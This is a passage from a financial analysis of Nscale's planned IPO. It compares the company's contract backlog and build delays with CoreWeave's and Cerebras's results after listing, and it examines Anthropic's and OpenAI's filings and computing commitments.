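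Nscale found replacements each time. Microsoft took over the Norwegian capacity, Google planned to take OpenAI's place in Britain, and Anthropic took part of what Microsoft had given up at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. These replacements are some of the best evidence of demand in Nscale's record, because a supplier in a market with too much capacity would have struggled to find new tenants of that size within months. The Monarch deal is less impressive than its contract value suggests, because Anthropic signed for 460 megawatts, about a third of the 1,350 that Microsoft had been interested in.

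### Late sites in Britain and Norway

Nscale's first data centre of its own in Britain is at Loughton in Essex. The company promised to open the site in the fourth quarter of 2026, then moved the date to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Times. The lack of a grid connection has since put the new date in doubt.

Nscale was also behind its plans in Norway, where it aimed to have 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. With three and a half months left, it had deployed only about a quarter of that number across all its sites worldwide. The change of customer in April may have altered the schedule, so the shortfall isn't necessarily the builders' fault. Even so, Nscale's early targets are a poor guide to when revenue will arrive.

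Neither country shows evidence of overbuilding. The difficulty at both sites has been getting capacity ready, and Microsoft was willing to take the Norwegian capacity when OpenAI left. Such delays tend to keep computing power scarce, which helps suppliers already operating. But they cost Nscale money and may give customers with contractual deadlines the right to leave.

### Is the backlog a good basis for the share price?

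Critics object that investors would be paying for data centres that don't exist. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls the company a "puny, relatively new entrant" among neoclouds, but acknowledges its fast growth and large backlog. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) describes Nscale's potential as untested.

The numbers support this criticism. A valuation of $35 billion is about 52 times Nscale's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but less than twice the illustrative $18.1 billion. An investor who considers $35 billion a fair price is therefore relying almost entirely on sites that Nscale has not yet finished or, in many cases, even financed.

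The main defence of a backlog like this is that take-or-pay contracts secure the cash flow. This argument is strong for a finished data centre with a customer that can pay. Such contracts would protect Nscale through several years of weak demand, whereas a company that rents out chips by the hour has no such protection.

But the argument doesn't address the critics' objection, which is about the period before delivery, when the clause gives no protection. In November, about 94% of the contract value came from contracts that were not yet active.

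The contracts are nevertheless good evidence of demand. Microsoft and Anthropic know more than outside analysts about how much computing power they will need, and they have promised to pay for it over five or six years. Nscale also signed most of these deals before building, which is safer than building first and looking for tenants later. Its shareholders could still lose heavily if it never finishes some of the sites, but the cause would be building too little to meet its contracts, not overbuilding.

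That demand may be less firm if the price of computing falls by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic agreed to its rent in August 2026, when large buyers were competing for capacity. If rents have risen by the time the first building is due, Anthropic will want to keep its contract and will have good reason to forgive a delay of a few months. If rents have fallen, it could save money by terminating over a missed milestone and renting elsewhere, or by threatening to terminate to negotiate a lower price. Nscale's largest contract would therefore be least reliable in a glut, when it would also be hardest to find another tenant.

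## What happened to CoreWeave and Cerebras after they listed

Nscale is asking investors to rely on forecasts for data centres it has yet to build. CoreWeave asked for something similar when it listed in March 2025, and has since reported seven quarters of results. Cerebras listed in May 2026, so its record is shorter. Their results show how far each company has delivered what it told investors to expect.

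### CoreWeave's position in March 2025

Fortune (2025), citing CoreWeave's S-1, reported that the company had revenue of $1.92 billion in 2024, up from $16 million two years earlier, and a net loss of $863 million. The business still made an operating profit of $324 million. Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Registration Filing summary* gives an adjusted net loss of only $65 million, which leaves out items such as changes in the value of financial instruments.

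The bigger worries were debt and dependence on one customer. CoreWeave owed about $8 billion and had spent $8.7 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, more than four times its revenue. Microsoft accounted for 62% of revenue, and a second customer accounted for 15%.

CoreWeave had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, which could have raised $2.7 billion. It sold 37.5 million at $40 and raised $1.5 billion. BNN Bloomberg (2025) attributes the cut to a volatile stock market. Wang, in *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave downsizes US IPO*, also mentions investors' concern about CoreWeave's reliance on Microsoft and the cost of its business.

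Nvidia reportedly ordered $250 million of the shares, a sixth of the offering. It was already CoreWeave's main chip supplier and owned about 6% of the company, so it gained from CoreWeave's growth. Its order gave some support to even the reduced price, and is weak evidence of what an independent investor would have paid.

CoreWeave received $1.42 billion after underwriting fees, according to its *Prospectus*. That was enough to cover about two months of capital expenditure at its 2024 rate.

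### Did the contracts turn into revenue?

At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had $15.1 billion of remaining performance obligations. Its contracts lasted about four years on average, according to Quartr, so these obligations work out to very roughly $3.8 billion of revenue a year. CoreWeave now expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026. Most of that must come from contracts it signed after 2024, or from higher prices.

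| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37bn | $2.58bn | $3.66bn |
| Net loss | $110m | $626m | $709m |
| Net loss per dollar of revenue | $0.08 | $0.24 | $0.19 |
| Interest | $310m | $640m | $846m |
| Interest per dollar of revenue | $0.23 | $0.25 | $0.23 |
| Contract backlog at quarter's end | $55.6bn | $104bn | $132.5bn |
| Power in use | 590 MW | 1,500 MW | over 1,700 MW |
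| Power under contract | 2,900 MW | 3,700 MW | over 4,600 MW |

*CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) gives the latest revenue, loss and interest figures, and *CoreWeave Q2营收翻倍超预期* (杨, 2026) gives those for the second quarter. The backlog is a slightly looser measure than remaining performance obligations. CoreWeave explained in a release on Business Wire that the backlog also includes other amounts the company estimates it will earn.

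The power figures are the best test of whether CoreWeave could build what it had promised. At the end of 2024 it had 360 megawatts in use and 1,300 under contract. Eighteen months later it had 1,500 in use, more than its contracted total when it listed. Some of that power may have come from later deals, but the company had clearly opened sites on a large scale.

In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because of a delay in opening a data centre. Fortune (2025) reported that the company also cut its planned capital expenditure for 2025 from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion, and predicted that the 2026 figure would be well over double that. The latest forecast for 2026 is $37 billion to $39 billion, so the company postponed the spending rather than cancelling it.

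CoreWeave's new contracts have arrived unevenly, so a single quarter's orders could have understated or overstated demand. Revenue plus the change in backlog, a rough measure of new business, was about $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $32 billion in the third. About $25 billion of the third-quarter total came in the first six weeks, before CoreWeave reported its second-quarter results on 11 August. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that day that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune (2026).

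CoreWeave also benefited from higher prices. Its managers said they had raised prices by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). In November the company raised its 2026 revenue forecast but kept its forecast for power in use at the end of the year at more than 1,850 megawatts, so it expects to earn more from roughly the same capacity. That is good evidence of a shortage in 2026, but the extra income could disappear if supply catches up.

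### Why CoreWeave still loses money

CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter of 2026, after three straight quarterly operating losses, but had to pay four times that amount in interest. Its debt had reached $46.9 billion, almost six times its level when it listed.

Customers' commitments supplied 98% of the company's revenue, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). The company therefore charges for its capacity whether or not customers use it, so idle chips don't directly explain its net loss.

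CoreWeave's interest expense was 23% to 25% of revenue in each of the three quarters above, even though revenue nearly tripled. If that ratio stayed the same, the company would need an operating margin of about 23% to break even. Its operating margin was 17% in 2024 and under 6% in the third quarter of 2026.

The ratio should fall if CoreWeave slows its expansion, because some of the debt is paying for equipment that has only just started to earn rent or hasn't started yet. Margins may also improve. Yang reports that Intrator said contracts signed in the second quarter should have profit margins 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of other recent quarters. This is a company forecast, though, and CoreWeave expects interest to exceed its adjusted operating profit again in the fourth quarter.

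CoreWeave's IPO paid for little of its expansion. In the first nine months of 2026, the company spent $17.9 billion more on operations and equipment than its operations brought in. The IPO proceeds would have covered 8% of that gap. The rest came mainly from lenders, and access to public markets made it easier to sell bonds and more shares.

Customers are also providing more of the money. CoreWeave's operations generated $1.98 billion of cash in the third quarter, but customers' advance payments had grown by $2.13 billion. Without that growth, operating cash flow would have been slightly negative. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Advance payment is stronger evidence of demand than a signed contract alone, but customers who prepay become creditors if CoreWeave fails to deliver.

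### Less dependence on Microsoft, after a delay

Before the listing, CoreWeave expected Microsoft's share of future contracted revenue to fall below half, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia-Backed CoreWeave's IPO Comes In Below Expectations At $40 Per Share*. The customer table from CoreWeave's annual report, in *Wiki/Primary documents*, shows that Microsoft's share of revenue rose from 62% to 67% in 2025. An investor who looked only at the 2025 accounts might have concluded that CoreWeave's expectation was wrong.

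The largest customer's share of CoreWeave's backlog fell from about 85% at the start of 2025 to about 50% by June and no more than about 35% by September, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Meta, for example, had committed to pay up to $14.2 billion through 2031. Revenue took longer to diversify because CoreWeave first had to build the capacity for its new customers.

By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 30% of its revenue and the next largest for 24%. CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letter, and Sean points out that it may give the same letter to different companies in different periods. So the accounts don't show whether Microsoft is still the largest customer, or whether it is paying less than before.

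CoreWeave's business has broadened. Customers that each supplied less than 10% of its revenue paid about $450 million in total in the third quarter of 2025 and about $1.68 billion a year later. About 90% of CoreWeave's revenue growth over that year came from existing customers, which suggests that they wanted more of the service after trying it.

CoreWeave reduced its dependence on existing customers by winning new ones during a severe shortage of computing power. This is an encouraging precedent for Nscale, whose contracts are mostly with Microsoft and Anthropic, but Nscale may have to do the same in 2028 or later, under different conditions.

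### A good year for revenue and a bad autumn for the shares

CoreWeave's shares closed their first day at the $40 offer price, reached about $187 in June 2025, and then lost much of that gain. On 11 August 2026 they were still up more than 22% for the year, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave edges past quarterly revenue estimates* (2026). In October they fell by more than 40%, and trend's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026) links the fall to fears of an AI bubble.

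Third-quarter revenue was 42% higher than in the previous quarter and above analysts' forecasts, so the results did not show a fall in demand to match the fall in the share price. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, says investors were worried that rising interest rates had made it harder to raise capital. Some of CoreWeave's bonds had recently yielded more than 16%. Expensive credit can lower the share price of a company that needs to borrow so much, even when customers want all its chips.

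CoreWeave's shares traded at about $56.60 in mid-November, according to InTickers' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Stock Analysis*. Although the company's revenue was growing fast, investors who bought near the peak had lost about 70%, while those who bought at the IPO had gained about 41%. The peak price looks much more like a bubble than the offer price does, but a later fall alone cannot prove that buyers were irrational at the time.

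CoreWeave's loss per share implies that it had about 558 million shares in the third quarter. At $56.60 each, they were worth about $32 billion. Nscale reportedly hoped to be valued at $35 billion or more, although CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was 22 times as high. CoreWeave also has far more debt, so comparing the value of the shares doesn't compare the value of the whole businesses. Even so, an Nscale shareholder would have needed to expect much faster growth or much better profits than CoreWeave's investors did in November.

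### Cerebras sells chips and rents them out

Cerebras is a Californian company that designs unusually large chips. Manufacturers normally cut a round silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras turns almost the whole wafer into one chip, about the size of a dinner plate. Data can move faster within a chip than between chips, which helps AI models produce answers quickly. Some customers buy complete machines from Cerebras, while others pay to use machines that it runs in data centres.

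Cerebras competes partly with Nvidia and partly with the neoclouds. It designs its own chips, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, but it has to cover their development costs. When it sells a machine, it can also collect the full price soon after delivery, whereas a neocloud collects rent over years.

Cerebras first filed publicly for an IPO in September 2024. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025 and filed again in April 2026.

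In the new S-1, Cerebras reported revenue of about $510 million for 2025, up from about $290 million in 2024. It also reported a net profit of about $238 million, but it would have made a loss without one-off gains. The profit made Cerebras's business look better than it was, while CoreWeave's net loss had the opposite effect.

Cerebras still depended heavily on Abu Dhabi. G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence together supplied about 86% of its 2025 revenue. The S-1 described a way to reduce this dependence, but it involved relying on another large customer, OpenAI.

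OpenAI had agreed to buy more than $20 billion of computing from Cerebras, about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. OpenAI had also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants to buy about 33 million shares for almost nothing if it meets certain conditions, including buying enough computing. At the IPO price, those shares would be worth about $6 billion.

The warrants work like a discount. Suppose a customer pays $20 for a service and also receives $3 worth of the supplier's shares. The real price is $17, and the supplier's existing shareholders bear the difference because they own a smaller part of the company. OpenAI's contract is still evidence that it wants fast computing, but the contract's full value overstates what OpenAI is really paying. OpenAI also gains when Cerebras's share price rises, and news of a large OpenAI contract is likely to raise it.

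The loan gives Cerebras the money it needs for machines and data-centre space before OpenAI can use them. Nscale has a similar need for money before Anthropic starts to pay. But the loan increases Cerebras's exposure to OpenAI, which is now its customer, lender and potential shareholder. If OpenAI ran short of money, Cerebras could lose expected revenue and a source of finance at the same time.

### Cerebras after its IPO

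Investors received Cerebras much more warmly than they had CoreWeave. Cerebras sold shares at $185 each in May 2026 and raised about $5.5 billion, nearly four times as much as CoreWeave had. The shares closed at about $311 on the first day, a rise of 68%.

Most existing shareholders could not yet sell, so the rise in Cerebras's share price reflected demand for only the small part of the company on sale. Cerebras could probably have raised more money for the same number of shares, so part of the new shareholders' gain came at the company's expense.

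In the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras reported revenue of $210.8 million, or about $843 million a year at that rate. Cloud revenue, which comes from customers who rent its computing, rose 265% from a year earlier, while hardware revenue fell. The company raised its forecast and had a new deal with Microsoft, which could make it less dependent on OpenAI and Abu Dhabi.

If Cerebras rents out machines instead of selling them, its hardware revenue can fall even as more customers use its chips, so the decline isn't necessarily a sign of weak demand. Renting out a machine may earn more in total than selling it, but the money arrives over several years. Renting also requires more capital, which makes Cerebras's business more like Nscale's.

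Cerebras's finance chief said that data-centre capacity was limiting sales. A finance chief has reason to blame supply rather than demand, but the growth in cloud revenue makes the explanation believable. It also fits with CoreWeave's sold-out capacity and Nscale's delays in Britain. All three companies had more trouble getting sites ready than finding customers.

This is good for Nscale's buildings and power, because Cerebras needs the kind of space that Nscale is developing. It is less clearly good for the GPUs that Nscale has bought, because customers may pay less for them if Cerebras's chips take a large share of the market from Nvidia's.

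### Nscale is at an earlier stage

CoreWeave is the closer comparison, but it was a much more mature company when it filed its S-1.

| | CoreWeave, 2024 | Nscale, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.92bn in the year | $307.5m in nine months |
| Operating result per dollar of revenue | profit of $0.17 | loss of $2.72 |
| Net loss per dollar of revenue | $0.45 | $5.50 |
| Data centres in operation | 32 | 5 |
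| GPUs in operation | over 250,000 | about 25,000 |
| Power in use, as a share of contracted power | 28% | 4% to 5% |
| Contracts as a multiple of annual revenue | 8 | about 158 |

The last row uses remaining performance obligations for CoreWeave, but total contract value and annualised third-quarter revenue for Nscale. The real difference is therefore probably somewhat smaller, but it would still be very large.

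CoreWeave in 2023 may be a fairer comparison for Nscale. It had a net loss of $594 million on revenue of $229 million, or $2.59 per dollar of revenue, about half of Nscale's ratio. At the end of that year, it had $9.9 billion of remaining performance obligations, 43 times its revenue. In 2024, its revenue grew more than eightfold and it made an operating profit.

CoreWeave is the best precedent for Nscale's argument that costs come before revenue. A neocloud with large losses and little revenue can become much healthier within a year once its sites open. But CoreWeave waited until after that year to file publicly, so its private investors and lenders had already taken the risk that Nscale is asking public investors to take.

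Another neocloud, CoreWeave, has already built on the scale that Nscale's contracts require. It added about 1,340 megawatts of power in use in the 21 months after the end of 2024, roughly what Nscale still has to add. But this increased CoreWeave's capacity nearly fivefold, while Nscale would have to increase its capacity about twentyfold, with less experience and fewer existing sites to bring in cash.

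Nscale's illustration of its future earnings implies a margin of 75% before interest, tax and depreciation. CoreWeave's equivalent margin fell from 65% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61% a year later and 59% in the second quarter of 2026.

If the Monarch contract with Anthropic had a 60% margin instead of 75%, it would leave about $4.5 billion a year after running costs, or $26.8 billion over six years. Assuming the assets were worth nothing at the end, Nscale would earn only about 3% a year if the capacity cost $24.2 billion, and would lose $3.2 billion if it cost $30 billion. Nscale may do better than this because it will own the site, whereas CoreWeave's running costs include rent on many of its buildings. Even so, a fairly modest increase in running costs could remove most of the profit.

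Nscale also expects to earn more per megawatt than CoreWeave, whose third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $9 million a year for each megawatt in use. Nscale's illustration works out at about $13 million, and its Anthropic contract at about $16 million. Higher rent is plausible because newer chips can do more work with the same electricity, but CoreWeave's results don't yet show that customers will pay that much on average across all of a company's capacity.

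### Two survivors are a small and selective sample

CoreWeave and Cerebras show that a computing supplier can grow quickly from a few large contracts, and that heavy dependence on one customer doesn't always last. But these two cases don't establish how often this happens, because a neocloud that runs out of money before filing an S-1 leaves no public accounts.

If 20 neoclouds start up and only four grow large enough to list, someone who looks only at the listed companies will see four businesses that found customers, raised money and opened data centres. But a new company with no other evidence in its favour would have had only a one-in-five chance of joining them.

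Nscale has signed large contracts and raised billions of dollars, so its chances should be better than those of an average start-up, but it hasn't yet raised money from public investors. A company whose first attempt to list fails can still succeed later. Cerebras appeared to have failed to list in late 2025, but seven months later it completed one of the largest IPOs of 2026.

CoreWeave and Cerebras both have OpenAI as a customer, and both benefited from the shortage of computing power in 2026. A fall in demand from a few AI developers could therefore hurt them at the same time. Their good results are closer to one piece of evidence that the market was strong than to two separate pieces of evidence that the business works.

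Neither company's record since listing covers a full cycle of building, renting and finding the next tenant. CoreWeave's contracts averaged about four years at the end of 2024, so many have yet to expire. The price it can charge for the same chips after that will matter a great deal to Nscale, because Monarch's profit may depend on what the site and its used chips can earn once Anthropic's contract ends.

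## The filings of Anthropic and OpenAI, which buy the computing power

Anthropic has to pay Nscale rent for six years, and what Monarch can earn from its next tenant won't be known until then. OpenAI has pulled out of its Nscale projects but remains a customer of CoreWeave and Cerebras. Developers like these rent much of the neoclouds' capacity and pay for it by selling AI to businesses and consumers. If that income falls short, they must pay the rent with investors' money or stop paying.

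Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times before listing, so outsiders can study its accounts in detail. OpenAI's draft filing is still confidential.

### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay based on usage.

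The revenue and operating results in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the computing costs come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
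| Computing and infrastructure costs | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Computing costs per dollar of revenue | $0.71 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating result | loss of $1.67bn | profit of $0.97bn | loss of $0.57bn |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Short-term computing made up about half of the quarter's computing bill. If Anthropic could have bought the same capacity for 20% less on long contracts, it would have saved $1 billion and made a small profit. The high price of short-term capacity is good evidence of a shortage in mid-2026, because customers renting at short notice would expect a discount if many chips were idle.

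Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months was $1.26 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with $2.72 at Nscale. Its net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the first-half loss came from notes that Anthropic had to revalue as its shares rose in value, as also happened at Sharon AI. He puts Anthropic's cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion.

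Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue that grew faster than the cost of capacity it had bought in advance. Buying in advance would hurt the company if revenue fell, because much of the cost would stay the same.

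### Many customers, but few long contracts

Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the 12 months to the end of September. More than 1,900 brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million.

These numbers don't show how much Anthropic depends on its largest customers. If each customer had spent just enough to enter its group, all 11,900 would have paid about $5.2 billion, or 15% of Anthropic's roughly $35 billion in revenue for those 12 months. The rest could have come from a few companies that spent very heavily or from many smaller customers.

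Anthropic's existing customers are buying more. Its net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year ago, was about 900%. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) had underestimated it at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

But this fast growth also means the record is short. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so about 92% of its revenue a year later came from growth since then. Most of this customer spending has not yet gone through an annual budget review or a recession.

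Many of Anthropic's customers can also cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It is trying to lengthen its contracts by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to spending a minimum amount over several years.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

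Anthropic's commitments to its own suppliers are far longer. They came to $900.9 billion in the November amendments to the S-1, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The table lists the largest published items. Those for SpaceX and the direct leases come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and those for the three hyperscalers come from Sean.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
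|---|---|---|
| Partners that will run data centres for Anthropic | $125.2bn of rent | Five-year leases |
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | 2026 to 2029 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | Six years from late 2027 or 2028 |

Leases of chips and buildings probably account for most of what the table leaves out. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Other companies own the data centres, and they can borrow to build them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

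Some of these promises are much firmer than others. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. With Microsoft, it can cancel capacity that has not been delivered. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027. It counts a further $213.8 billion that depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that one side can terminate, a description that also fits Nscale's contract.

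Nscale accounts for about 5% of Anthropic's commitments, while Anthropic accounts for more than 40% of Nscale's contracts. If Monarch failed, Nscale would lose its largest contract, and Anthropic would have less capacity than planned but could still draw on its other suppliers.

Anthropic also plans to rely more on the data centres it leases directly, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that it wants to depend less on Google, Amazon and Microsoft because they compete with it for customers and may keep scarce capacity for themselves. In the long run this could hurt neoclouds, because a tenant that leases its own buildings and chips has less need for a company that provides them as a package. Nscale could still compete to supply the buildings and the power.

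### Ordering capacity before the demand exists

Anthropic usually orders computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Suppose a developer expects revenue of $100 next year and orders $55 of computing. If its revenue turns out to be $60, it has $5 left for staff and all other expenses. If customers want $150 worth of service, it must turn some of them away or rent more computing at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

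Anthropic acknowledges both risks in its S-1. It says it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and also says "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". It warns that it may have to cut its prices.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning a result it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. If Anthropic has kept to this rule, it should be able to pay its suppliers even after a disappointing few years. But Amodei was speaking before the company signed its current deals with Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Nscale, and outsiders can't check what growth it placed at the 10th percentile when it signed them.

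### How fast does revenue have to grow?

Anthropic gives enough dates to work out when the bills fall due.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | $30bn |

Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $81 billion at the end of October. If revenue stayed at that level until September 2027, Anthropic would have about $10 billion left after paying $70.7 billion for computing. Its other costs, excluding the donation charges, ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. At that rate, it would be about $12 billion short, and would need revenue of about $93 billion, 15% above October's rate, to break even.

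Paying for computing power would be harder for Anthropic from October 2027 to December 2030. The table below shows how much revenue it would need by May 2029, the midpoint of that period, to pay $117 billion a year. May 2029 is about two and a half years after October 2026.

| Share of revenue spent on computing | Revenue needed | Multiple of October's rate | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
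| 100% | $117bn | 1.4 | 16% |
| 67% | $175bn | 2.2 | 35% |
| 50% | $234bn | 2.9 | 52% |

At 100%, Anthropic's revenue would cover only its computing costs. Its other costs were about a third of revenue in the third quarter, so it would break even at roughly 67%. The 50% in the last row is close to its second-quarter figure.

Growth of 35% a year is slow for Anthropic, whose revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters alone. The company would have to raise its annualized revenue by $94 billion from its October level. The rise between those two quarters added about $22 billion in annualized revenue, so four or five more increases of that size would be enough, and Anthropic has about ten quarters to achieve them.

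The calculation probably understates what Anthropic will pay. The company expects to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion on computing that it leaves out of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If revenue grew quickly, Anthropic would also need capacity that it hasn't ordered yet. But some of the $213.8 billion of conditional commitments may never fall due.

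The first-year total may be too low as well. An earlier version of that total was $69.8 billion. By Cape Fear Advisors' figures, about $50 billion of it came from long-term and conditional commitments. The remaining $20 billion is roughly what SpaceX would charge for six months at full delivery, so Anthropic seems to have counted the SpaceX agreements only up to the earliest date it could leave. If Anthropic stays for the whole year, it could pay about $17 billion more.

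The Financial Times calculated that Anthropic would need much more, about $602 billion in annual revenue, EconoTimes reports. It treated the commitments as roughly $1 trillion of invested capital and assumed a 20% return after tax, or $200 billion of profit a year. It also assumed a 17% tax rate and a 40% operating margin.

This estimate is too strict a test of whether Anthropic can pay its bills. About half of the money isn't due until after 2030, and much of it is rent that Anthropic will pay out of each year's revenue rather than invest upfront. The estimate is more useful as a reminder that a company can pay all its suppliers and still earn too little to justify a high share price.

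### The largest IPO on record

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1. By 17 November it was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders would sell 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion.

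Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that they closed at just over $97. That was 17% above the offer price but about 13% below the opening price. The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because of worries about AI.

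Anthropic raised more than it had planned in a weak market, whereas CoreWeave had to cut the size and price of its offering in 2025. Investors were evidently still willing to finance a large AI developer in November 2026, but that is weak evidence that they would finance Nscale, which has a much shorter record and far less revenue.

Anthropic (2026) reported at the closing that the banks had used their option to buy more shares, which raised the IPO total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this before fees. It also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies in its supply chain: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

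Some of that $26.0 billion will probably return to the same companies as payment for chips and cloud services, which is a form of circular financing. The $26.0 billion equals 37% of Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027, but only 6% of its commitments through 2030. The suppliers' purchase is therefore too small to explain most of the computing Anthropic has ordered.

Anthropic could use this money to survive a long period without growth. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales added up to $117.6 billion more. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, its other costs stayed at $23 billion and it paid every commitment on schedule, it would use up about $12 billion in the year to September 2027 and $59 billion a year after that. It would have roughly $45 billion left at the end of 2030.

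If Anthropic's revenue instead immediately halved, to about $40 billion a year, its money would run out around September 2029. Monarch would then be about two years into its six-year contract, if it opened on time. These rough estimates leave out tax and interest, and in practice Anthropic would cancel whatever it could long before its money ran out. Nscale's rent looks fairly safe if Anthropic stops growing, but not if Anthropic loses many of its customers.

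### OpenAI without a prospectus

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, and the company now plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan. In November Altman told the news site Semafor that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply. If he is right, a lack of buyers is unlikely to explain the delay, but an executive who plans to sell shares has good reason to say that demand is high.

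OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its figures come from journalists and its own executives. The most detailed are from its audited accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. Nearly half of its costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

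OpenAI therefore had an operating loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Comparing this with Anthropic's 4 cents would be unfair, because that figure is for 2026. Anthropic also spent far more than it earned in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's results may have improved as much since then, but it has published no accounts showing this.

The best-known figure for OpenAI's computing commitments comes from a company statement in November 2025, when Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, or 13 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Altman did not list the contracts or their cancellation terms, and OpenAI has since dropped or paused some projects, including the two with Nscale. The total may therefore include plans that OpenAI can abandon cheaply, which makes it much weaker evidence of future demand than the minimum payments in Anthropic's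 S-1.

### Does rising revenue prove lasting demand?

People who expect the building boom to last often point to the industry's rising revenue. Critics object that much of this revenue comes from a few buyers who pay with money raised by selling shares.

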